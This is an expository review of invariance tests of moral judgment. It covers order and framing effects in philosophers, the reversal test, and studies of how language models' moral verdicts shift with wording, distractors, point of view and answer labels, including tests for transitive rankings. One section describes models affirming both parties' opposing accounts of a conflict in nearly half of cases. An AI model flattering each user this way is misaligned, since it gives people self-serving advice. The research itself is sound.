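Many earlier experiments had found similar effects in students and other non-philosophers. Some philosophers argued in response that trained philosophers have better intuitions about such cases, so the failings of undergraduates do not discredit the use of intuitions in philosophy. This argument became known as the *expertise defence*.

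In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this by changing the order in which people read familiar cases. One pair was the switch case and a variant in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man in front of it. Among philosophers, 54% rated the two actions as morally equivalent when the switch case came first, and 73% did when the pushing case came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for academics in other fields, and 50% and 75% for philosophers with a PhD and a specialisation or competence in ethics.

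The shift occurs because people's views of the switch are less firm than their views of the push. Most people condemn pushing the man whether they read about that case first or second. People who have just condemned it tend to judge the switch more harshly too, but approving the switch first does not make people more lenient about the push.

Order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. It is the standard explanation of why throwing the switch might be acceptable when pushing the man is not. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read the switch case first, and 46% if they had read the pushing case first. When the experimenters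 also varied the order of two cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl, endorsement ranged from 28% to 70%. Schwitzgebel concludes that in such cases philosophers are more skilled at finding principles to justify a verdict afterwards than at applying principles to reach one.

That conclusion now looks less secure than the finding about verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They found no detectable difference between the philosophers who read the switch case first, 59% of whom endorsed double effect, and those who read it second, 62% of whom did. But only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original experiment and unfamiliar with the earlier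 research, so the new result doesn't refute the old one.

The effect on verdicts did replicate, and the philosophers were about as susceptible to it as everyone else. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. The average for throwing the switch was 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from slightly good to slightly bad. Across all participants, 24% rated the switch and the push equally when the switch came first, and 45% did when it came second.

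To help the philosophers do better, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long as the rest but were just as sensitive to order. Participants who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand were no less sensitive. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two actions equally was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

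### Lives saved and lives lost

The same participants also read about a disease expected to kill 800 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read this version, while others read about the same programmes described by how many people would die. A parallel pair of cases concerned a nuclear accident. Of the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths, but only 32% did when it mentioned people saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

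The formula assumes that one answer is right and the other wrong, so we can't use half of that 47-point gap to conclude that at least 23.5% of the philosophers' choices were mistaken. Each programme would save 200 lives on average, so a philosopher might reasonably think them equally good, and if they are, neither choice is an error. She would be mistaken only if she let the wording break the tie and then claimed that her choice was better. This defence is less plausible for the yes-or-no question about shooting a captive.

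David Mandel has suggested that the two descriptions convey different facts. If people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, the safe programme looks better than intended, and if they take "will die" to mean at least that many will die, it looks worse. It would then be sensible to prefer the gamble only under the second description. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should affect people equally whether a case comes first or second, but the gap was smaller when a case came second, apparently because people were still influenced by the description they had read first. They also point out that participants who knew the research on framing did no better, though they presumably knew that the numbers were exact.

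Later work gives the expertise defence a little support. In Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Horvath and Wiegmann say other researchers have since confirmed the findings about order. Their own study compared expert ethicists with laypeople on five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases but did slightly better than the laypeople on others. So philosophical training may protect people against some irrelevant influences, but not all.

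The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe reviewed research on philosophical intuitions and found them largely stable. The trolley results are compatible with this, since a shift from 54% to 73% could occur even if four in five philosophers would give the same answer in either order. The cases are also not typical. In the comments below his post, Schwitzgebel explains that he and Cushman wanted to make the effect as large as they could, to see whether endorsement of principles would change too. Their experiments are good evidence that order can affect philosophers' verdicts, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

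### The reversal test

Judgments can also depend on which option is the current state of affairs. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% preferred the reliable service at its higher price. This isn't a clean invariance test, because customers weren't randomly assigned to a service and some may have adapted their homes to the one they had. But Bostrom and Ord cite many other experiments with similar results, and define *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

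For big moral questions, no experimenter can give half the participants a different status quo. Bostrom and Ord therefore offer a test that people can carry out by thinking. Suppose someone believes that a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Would it be good, then, to *lower* human intelligence? Almost everyone says no. But if $f(x)$ is how good the consequences are at intelligence level $x$, and $d$ is a small change, this person now believes that

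$$f(x-d)<f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x+d)<f(x)$$

In other words, our present level is a local peak. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be a surprising coincidence if humanity had ended up on one. The person should therefore explain why we have, and if they can't, we should suspect status quo bias.

Sometimes there is a good explanation. Evolution has probably kept the human heart close to the best size for the body. The United States might be right to keep its units of measurement, even though metric units are better, because switching would be expensive. Someone can also pass the test by accepting the reversed proposal. For example, Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because it gives parents more control over their children's traits, and he seems to think parents already have too much.

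An opponent of enhancement could still appeal to the costs and risks of change, so Bostrom and Ord add a *double reversal test*. Imagine that a poison enters the water supply and can't be removed. It will cause mild brain damage, but doctors have a therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Surely people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will gradually become more intelligent than people are now. If we think we shouldn't add new poison to prevent this, we seem to think that a population with enhanced intelligence is better than one without it, even after allowing for the costs and risks of getting there. It would then be hard to explain why enhancement is bad when there was never any poison.

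Bostrom and Ord say that the test concerns consequences only, and that a distinction between acting and allowing might separate the two situations. That distinction matters more than they suggest, because anyone who believes it is wrong to harm people will refuse to poison the water, whatever level of intelligence they think is best. Refusing may therefore be evidence of a rule against harming people rather than of a view about how good it would be for everyone to be cleverer.

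Nebel's deeper objection, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), is that favouring the status quo can be rational. On one view he develops, we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist. A town might prefer to keep its old library rather than replace it with a slightly better one, but would have wanted to keep the better one if that had been built first. On this view, the town's preference can be rational, because which library it has reason to preserve depends on which one exists. Nebel accepts that failing the reversal test is evidence, though fallible, of irrational bias. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

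### Who decides what is irrelevant

The dispute about the library affects every invariance test. Before experimenters can count a changed answer as a mistake, they must decide that the change in the case doesn't matter, and that is itself a philosophical judgment.

Hardly any philosopher would cite the order of two cases as a reason for a verdict, so order is about as clear an example of an irrelevant factor as there is. But Sam Rickless, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, suggests that people who read the switch case first tend to notice that the bystander merely diverts a threat, while people who read it after the pushing case tend to notice that he acts. A person might learn something from one case that bears on the other. This could explain why a student changes her mind, but it is less convincing for an ethicist who has known both cases for decades. The philosophers who reported knowing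 the trolley problem were just as sensitive to order as those who didn't.

The difference between doing harm and allowing it is a much more disputed example. In another pair of cases from Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), one person snatches a life preserver from someone who is drowning, and another fails to offer their own. Suppose that 90% of one group condemned the snatching and 30% of another group condemned the failure to help. If the difference between doing and allowing is morally irrelevant, at least 40% of those answers must be wrong, because the two groups' error rates average 40% if condemning is right and 60% if it is not. If the difference is relevant, all the answers could be right. More participants would not settle whether it is relevant, because a utilitarian would still see the result as evidence of bias, and an opponent could still see it as evidence that people understand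 an important distinction.

Nebel notes that critics of status quo bias seem to treat this distinction as irrelevant, along with other considerations such as how long something has existed and how much people have already invested in it. Each of these assumptions can be challenged. Nebel himself challenges the one about existing things, and he cites a paper by Thomas Kelly that questions the one about past investment.

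The change from "you" to "Jim" is an intermediate case. Almost no moral theory permits an act for one person and forbids it for another in exactly the same position. But Tobia and colleagues consider that philosophers may assume their own motives are better than Jim's, and that motives matter. They reply that a defender of the philosophers would have to show that philosophers believe this and that it is true. The little evidence they know of is discouraging, since ethicists do not seem to behave better than other people.

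An experimenter can rely less on contested assumptions by holding people to their own standards. Schwitzgebel and Cushman do something like this when they describe biasing factors as ones they assume philosophers would not accept as legitimate on reflection. An experimenter could go further and ask each participant in advance which factors are legitimate. A utilitarian who says that doing and allowing are equivalent, and then condemns only the snatching, has made a mistake by her own standards. This version of the test is fairer but detects less, because it never counts drawing the distinction as a mistake for people who believe in it.

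### Why a steady judgment can still be wrong

If everyone in both groups gives the same answer, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are equal and the minimum error rate is zero, but the true error rate could still be 100%. A person who answers "no" to every moral question passes every invariance test, and so does a model that applies the same false premise however the question is worded. Widespread agreement doesn't rule out error, because whatever gave one person a false intuition, perhaps evolution, may have given it to everyone else.

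Efforts to make people more consistent can make their answers steadier without making them more accurate. One reader of Schwitzgebel's post proposed telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider their answers. Schwitzgebel replied that the warning might weaken the effect, but might also strengthen it by making people more anxious to match what they had already said. He added that even if the answers settled, they might do so in a way unrelated to the moral truth.

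## Experiments on language models: rewording, distraction and switched sides

Experimenters can run an invariance test on a single language model by giving it each version of a case in a new conversation. But most models generate text partly at random, so their verdicts can differ even when the wording is identical. Experimenters therefore need to know how often verdicts change across repeated runs of the same wording, and should count only changes beyond that rate.

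### Answering "no" to opposite questions

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, according to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. When the greater good required breaking a moral rule, the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, a tendency to endorse inaction over action.

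A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. Cheung and colleagues also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so its decision depended on the wording of the question. People did not have this tendency. The technology news site 404 Media gives the example of someone who hates their job but helps a lot of people by doing it. Suppose a model answers "no" both when asked whether this person should quit and when asked whether they should stay. The person must do one or the other, so if one option is better, at least one answer is wrong.

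The omission bias is weaker evidence of a mistake, because it may reflect the disputed distinction between doing harm and allowing it. The human answers aren't ground truth, so they can't settle that dispute.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten later models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, on twenty dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, one course of action had the better consequences and the other followed a moral rule. Let $p_+$ be the probability that a model favours the first course when "yes" is the answer that favours it, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" is. Huang measures the bias as

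$$b=p_+-p_-$$

A model with a settled view scores 0, and a model that always answers "no" scores −1. The most extreme score was −0.91, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, although Huang could read fewer of its answers than planned. If each dilemma has one right course, and opposing an action is the opposite of approving it, at least 45% of those answers were wrong.

That score comes from questions that listed "yes" before "no". Huang also reversed the order, which separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. The word "no" accounted for 0.70 of the 0.91, and its position at the end of the list accounted for the other 0.21. In an earlier study, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reported that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to a change of labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

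Newer models were not always less biased. Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned at maximum length. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, had a bias score close to zero on the usual yes-or-no test, but when Huang labelled the options A and B, it leaned by 0.42 towards whichever letter stood for the affirmative answer.

Most of these problems disappeared when models could state a decision in their own words. Other models then recorded which course of action each answer chose. About 97.5% of the answers committed to a course, and two recording models from different families never assigned the same answer to opposite courses. The decisions also agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of each course. So a model may have a fairly stable view of a dilemma that a yes-or-no question fails to bring out, but anyone who relies on the yes-or-no answer will still get bad advice.

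Huang's main analysis covers only 18 well-known dilemmas, which the models may have seen in training. It also assumes that anyone who doesn't approve of an action opposes it, though a person could neither approve of it nor oppose it.

### Contradictions between questions that differ

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) shows most clearly why questions need to be properly matched. It reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. The researchers wrote four dilemmas and added a sentence to each that suggested one of three ethical theories: deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism, or virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express). They wrote three versions of the sentence for each theory. Three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, answered the dilemmas. Gemini and human annotators then translated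 the answers into *modal logic*, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted, and the researchers compared the answers to the three versions pair by pair.

The 78% comes from one dilemma under one theory, where they judged seven of nine pairs to conflict. Their tables imply 19 conflicts among all 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even this lower figure is hard to interpret, because many of the prompts aren't equivalent. In the dilemma that produced the 78%, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the shop. The first prompt says that lying to her violates a universal duty and asks whether "this" is morally correct. The second says that telling her the truth puts a rule ahead of protecting a vulnerable person, and asks the same question. A model that approved of the lie and disapproved of telling the truth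 would be consistent. The third prompt also asks about telling the truth, so only the second and third prompts concern the same act. Across three models, only three of the nine pairs are therefore comparable, and at least four of the seven reported conflicts must come from the other six pairs.

Nokhiz and colleagues also treat two of Llama's answers as inconsistent when both could be true. According to the first, the moral correctness of the choice depends on motives and consequences, and according to the second, it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues call the answers inconsistent because these conditions differ in meaning, but conditions that differ in meaning can both be met. A contradiction requires a claim and its denial, and the translation of these two answers contains no such pair.

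A third difficulty appears in a dilemma about funding libraries. In one utilitarian prompt, money for small rural branches would do far more good than extra convenience for city dwellers. In another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. Utilitarians judge policies by their consequences, so they should answer these prompts differently. Some of the 19 conflicts may be genuine, but we can't tell from the study how often these models contradict themselves on equivalent questions.

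### Telling the story another way

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by keeping the events fixed and changing only how someone describes them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. In a separate test on 100 of the original posts, the researchers changed only the instructions.

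| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove a sentence, or alter or add a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Add a remark that makes the narrator look better or worse | 10.8% |
| Retell in the first person, without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Retell in the third person | 27.3% |
| Move the instructions to a separate opening message | 22.5% |
| Ask for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
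| Ask for open-ended advice instead of a verdict | 55.0% |

To measure random variation, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times. At least one verdict differed in 8.3% of cases, ranging from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek. They conclude that the 7.5% for trivial edits is within the noise. This comparison slightly favors the models, because when one run in three disagrees, a fourth will often match the majority. A single rerun of an unedited post should therefore differ from the majority verdict less than 8.3% of the time, so trivial edits may have had a small real effect.

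The retellings clearly had a larger effect, but the shift in point of view explains only part of it. The first-person version keeps the original point of view but drops the forum's language and ends by asking "Am I at fault?" Those changes altered 21.3% of verdicts, and switching to the third person raised the figure by only six more percentage points. The researchers also adapted their instructions to each format, and changing the instructions alone altered more than a fifth of the verdicts.

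The 55% for open-ended advice needs similar caution, because another model had to translate the advice into one of five possible verdicts, including "no verdict", and two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66% of the answers. Even so, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, and in only 9.2% when they gave open-ended advice. Four models designed to reason at length, including DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

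The added remarks are less useful as an invariance test because they may be relevant to the verdict. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended instead with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. His confidence doesn't change what he did, but it could be evidence about how he treats her.

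### Hearing each side in turn

A stricter test gives the model the same conflict twice, once from each party's side. For example, two roommates who argued over an unpaid bill might each describe the argument and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the model might reassure them both. An experimenter who read only one conversation might see no problem. Verdicts on the Reddit forum tend to favour the person who posts, so a model that reassured every poster would often agree with the forum. Its bias would become obvious only when the other party also asked.

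Cheng and colleagues ran a test of this kind on cases from the forum. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that the models in that test affirmed conflicting moral perspectives in nearly half of the cases when given opposing framings. If at least one answer in each conflicting pair is wrong, nearly a quarter of all the answers must be wrong, even if all the rest are right.

That calculation holds only if somebody was at fault and the two accounts contain the same facts. If nobody was at fault, the model can truthfully tell both roommates that they did nothing wrong. The facts have to match because real people leave out whatever makes them look bad. If one roommate mentions only being shouted at, and the other mentions only being owed money, the model may give each a reasonable answer to the story it was told. When the facts match and one party is to blame, the test can be used without knowing which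 one.

### Distracting stories

People seem to be more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, according to experiments cited in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026). To test whether language models are affected in a similar way, Shaw and colleagues put a short story or a picture before each moral question. They used 30 stories and 30 pictures, each set divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a railway station. They left out events that might excuse someone from a duty, such as a death in the family.

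The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and three much smaller models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. One set of questions offered a choice between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. When one action followed a moral rule and the other broke it, the researchers measured the probability that the model chose the action that followed the rule.

Their headline result is that Llama's score in easy cases like the hit-and-run fell by over 30 percentage points after unpleasant stories, but pleasant and neutral stories also lowered its score. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the average score of the worst-affected model by only a little over 10 points. Most of Llama's fall therefore seems to come from having any story in front of the question, which is still a failure of invariance but has little to do with emotion.

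GPT-4.1 was steadier. Unpleasant stories made it less likely to follow the rule in easy cases, but no story significantly changed its judgments of other people's behaviour. Pictures had little effect on the two models that saw them, with average shifts of less than two points. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to it. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it.

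Qwen3's written reasoning suggests another explanation for some of the shifts. After reading about an unpleasant roommate, it wrote that this experience might affect the user's decision and that the user might be in a bad mood. Shaw and colleagues observe that it was considering what someone would be *likely* to do. Both the story and the dilemma are about "you", so a model could treat them as one person's day and predict that person's behaviour. A bad morning is relevant to that prediction, though not to whether you should help someone who has been hit by a car.

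### Naming the same considerations in a noisy case

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) report the most optimistic result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, which used the same 30 stories. They built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short cases that models helped to write. The cases cover five areas of moral concern, such as harm and loyalty, in four social settings that range from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. They made noisy versions by adding one of the 30 stories, an unrelated chat history, or irrelevant details within the case. They then asked eight models to list every morally relevant feature. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B.

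To compare the lists without asking another model to judge them, Kilov and colleagues used an *embedding*, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction, and lower the more their directions differ. If $A$ is the list of features for the clean case and $B$ the list for the noisy one, the score is

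$$S(A\to B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\ \max_{b\in B}\ \cos(a,b)$$

They match each feature in the first list with the most similar feature in the second and average the similarities. They also calculate the score in the other direction, because a feature that appears only in the noisy list would not lower the first score.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. For comparison, the researchers also scored 500 pairs of lists from unrelated cases, which gave averages from 0.57 to 0.69 depending on the model. Each of these models scored well above its threshold under every kind of noise. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, scored close to or below the threshold in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least severe failures.

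The similarity score may miss smaller changes. Suppose a model lists ten features for a clean case, then repeats six of them word for word for the noisy version and replaces the other four with unrelated features, each scoring 0.61, the average for unrelated cases. The overall score would be about 0.84, which is typical of the study, even though four of the ten original considerations were gone. A model that kept all ten but reworded them could get the same score. Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing how similar a model's lists are when it is given the same clean case twice, which the study doesn't report. The number of features did change significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think the models were mostly dividing up the same content differently, but they accept that some of these changes could be moral ones.

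It is also hard to be sure that the added details are irrelevant. In one case, Anika wants to pay an agency to look after her ageing relatives, and her father wants the family to keep sharing the work. The noisy version mentions that Anika is a nurse and that her mother sighs softly during the discussion. Two experts reviewed 30 cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. But as a nurse, Anika may know better than her father what care the relatives need. Her mother's sigh might matter too, because Anika's complaint is that the tradition puts pressure on the women of the family.

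### Why the two kinds of result can both be right

In MORPH-1K, models identify what matters in a case, while in most of the other experiments they give a verdict. A model could list the benefit to patients and the death of the pig every time it considers the heart-valve experiment, but still switch from approval to condemnation if an unpleasant story led it to give the pig's death slightly more weight.

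Some direct evidence suggests that naming considerations and using them are different skills. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write checklists of what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and compared these with checklists by philosophers. Checklists from four small models, including Llama 3.2 3B, covered 81% to 86% of what the philosophers had listed. When the same models analysed the dilemmas, their answers scored only 54% to 58% against the philosophers' checklists. Zhu and Lazar point out that a good analysis need not mention everything, so the gap isn't purely a lack of skill, but it shows that models can list relevant considerations without using them in their answers.

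Shaw and colleagues found the biggest shifts in models with 3 or 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which answered most questions without reasoning first. Kilov and colleagues used newer and mostly much larger models, and had them reason at length. This probably explains some of the difference in results, though Shaw and colleagues found that larger models in the same family were sometimes more sensitive to the stories.

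The studies use very different standards for stability. Shaw and colleagues report any statistically significant change in the probability of an answer, even if the most likely answer stays the same. Kilov and colleagues count a model as stable if its two lists for the same case are more alike than its lists for unrelated cases. The equivalent standard for verdicts would be extremely lenient. The models that judged the Reddit posts kept about three-quarters of their verdicts when the story's point of view or style changed. They would almost certainly have passed, because their verdicts on two unrelated posts would agree much less often.

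## Whether a model's moral choices form a ranking

If a model weighs moral considerations against each other, its judgements about which of two wrongs is worse should be transitive. They should not form a cycle the way the professor's preferences among her three contracts did.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, use transitivity tests to distinguish *moral performance* (giving acceptable moral answers) from *moral competence* (giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable). If a model gives each wrong a number for how bad it is and always picks the higher number as worse, its choices must be transitive. That means if it picks A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it must also pick A as worse than C. If its choices break this rule, no scale of wrongness could have produced them.

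In one example, a model chooses between military targets. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would destroy an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. The model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. It might justify each choice well, but it can't have been choosing by how wrong each strike was.

### Testing for a ranking when choices vary

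Models don't always make the same choice, so researchers need to decide how much variation a ranking allows. Wasson and colleagues use three mathematical models of choice:

- The *weak utility model* requires a single ranking that the chooser follows at least half the time on every pair.
- The *high certainty model* requires a single ranking that the chooser follows at least 90% of the time on every pair.
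- The *general random utility model* lets the chooser have several rankings and draw one at random for each choice.

Suppose a language model compares lying to a patient (L), breaking a colleague's confidence (C) and skipping a safety check (S). It judges L worse than C 80% of the time, C worse than S 80% of the time, and S worse than L 70% of the time. Its majority choices form a cycle, so it fails the first two tests. It also fails the third. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of these three judgements, so if $P_{LC}$ is the probability of judging L worse than C, a mixture of rankings must satisfy

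$$P_{LC}+P_{CS}+P_{SL}\le 2$$

Here the sum is 2.3.

A model can pass the random utility test and still have a cycle. If it draws with equal probability from the rankings L-C-S, C-S-L and S-L-C, it judges L worse than C, C worse than S, and S worse than L with probability 2/3 each. These sum to exactly 2, the most the test allows. A model can also fit a ranking under the weak test but fail the random utility test. If it always judges L worse than C and C worse than S, but is split evenly between L and S, it fits the ranking L-C-S, but its sum is 2.5.

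### Seven kinds of wrong

Wasson and colleagues tested five models on violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They used one-sentence stories, grouped into six blocks from most to least severe by human ratings. The fifth block includes one story about a man who whips his pony for breaking loose (physical care) and another about a coach who celebrates with the team that just beat his own (loyalty).

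Seven stories make 21 pairs, and the researchers showed each model every pair in both orders. Each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices. The prompt asked for "1" or "2", and the researchers measured the probability of each answer being the model's first *token*, the unit of text a language model produces at each step.

| Model | Sets passing weak utility | Sets passing high certainty | Sets passing random utility | Cycles among 420 groups of three |
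|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 | 39 of 2,100 |

The last column counts the cycles that Wasson and colleagues list for the sets that failed the weak test. The models look more orderly in this column than in the others, because each set contains 35 groups of three stories and fails if even one group is cyclic. Fewer than 2% of all the groups were cyclic. If the choices were made by coin flip, a quarter of the groups would be cyclic and only 0.24% of sets would form a complete ranking.

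Some of the cycles were also systematic. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both failed on the second block, in both orders, because of the same three stories. In one, a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech. In another, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog. In the third, a former American general says he would never buy an American product.

The low pass rate for random utility is weaker evidence against a ranking, because choosers who are nearly certain can easily fail this test. If a model always judges L worse than C and C worse than S, but judges L worse than S only 95% of the time, the sum is 2.05 and the model fails. On one set, Llama 4 passed the high certainty test but failed the random utility test.

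### What happened when the order was reversed

Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This count includes very small changes. In the first block, for example, GPT-5.2 only swapped the principles it had ranked fifth and sixth.

Reversing the order moved physical care from the top three to the bottom three, and loyalty from the bottom three to the top three, in every ranking from Llama 4, Gemini and Grok. With the fifth block in reversed order, Gemini ranked the coach's celebration as the worst act and the whipping of the pony as the least bad.

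Gemini's original ranking for that block was identical to GPT-5.2's, and GPT-5.2's changed little when the order was reversed, so both models seem to have been responding to the stories rather than habitually picking whichever came first. Wasson and colleagues treat the reversals as an effect of presentation order. The reversals could also come from a mix-up over which number stood for which story, either by the models or in the processing of their answers. A mix-up would leave the pass counts for individual sets unchanged, because reversing a ranking doesn't affect its consistency, but it would distort any average over the two orders.

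### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, four of the five models passed both the weak and the random utility tests. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. Gemini's averaged probabilities passed the random utility test, though every individual set had failed it.

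A small example shows how this can happen:

| | L worse than C | C worse than S | S worse than L | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 70% | Cycle |
| Second set | 30% | 30% | 10% | Cycle in the other direction |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 40% | L, then C, then S |

Neither set forms a ranking, but their average does. Averaging also pulls probabilities towards one half, which makes the random utility test easier to pass. With three options, any probabilities between one third and two thirds will pass it.

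Wasson and colleagues write that no model's average ranking matched its ranking in any individual set. Their table supports this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. But GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking in both sets of the fourth block, so the average describes some of its actual choices. The agreement between models may also be partly due to the stories, since human raters considered the physical-care violation more serious than the loyalty violation in every block.

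The biggest limitation is that the researchers read each choice from the probabilities of the first token, with reasoning switched off. They couldn't extract these probabilities after a model had deliberated, and they left out Claude because it doesn't provide them. In Huang's experiments, most yes-or-no biases disappeared once models could answer in their own words, which suggests that this limitation may matter a lot.

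Reading a single token doesn't always produce cycles, though. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments this way and found that their choices were perfectly or nearly perfectly transitive, although changing an option's position could change how strongly a model preferred it. The investments differed only in expected return and risk, both given as numbers, so they were probably much easier to compare than an insult and an interrupted speech.

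### Earlier claims that models have coherent preferences

These results seem to conflict with *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models develop coherent preferences as they get larger. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes formed a cycle.

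Much of the conflict comes from what each study measures. Mazeika and colleagues report how rare cycles are, while Wasson and colleagues check whether a set has any. In the moral test, GPT-5.2 had cycles in about 0.5% of its groups of three, which is in line with Mazeika and colleagues' result, but it failed two of its 12 sets.

The studies also treat the order of the options differently. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the answers from both orders, arguing that a model may always pick "A" to express indifference when forced to choose. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders when the sum was raised to $10,000 and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Indifference is a sensible explanation here. They also note that a utility scale fits the averaged answers better, but this is less convincing because averaging can create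 a ranking that wasn't there before.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for the trend with capability. It had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out, and found fewer cycles in the choices of more capable models. But these were preferences between tasks, such as writing metaphors over sorting lists, and not moral judgements.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) studied the moral preferences of 39 models from 2024. In each of 160 rounds, a model chose one package of five answers from a list of 100. The answers stated how far it agreed with five claims, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Roughly, a model was inconsistent if it chose one package over another but its other choices implied the opposite preference.

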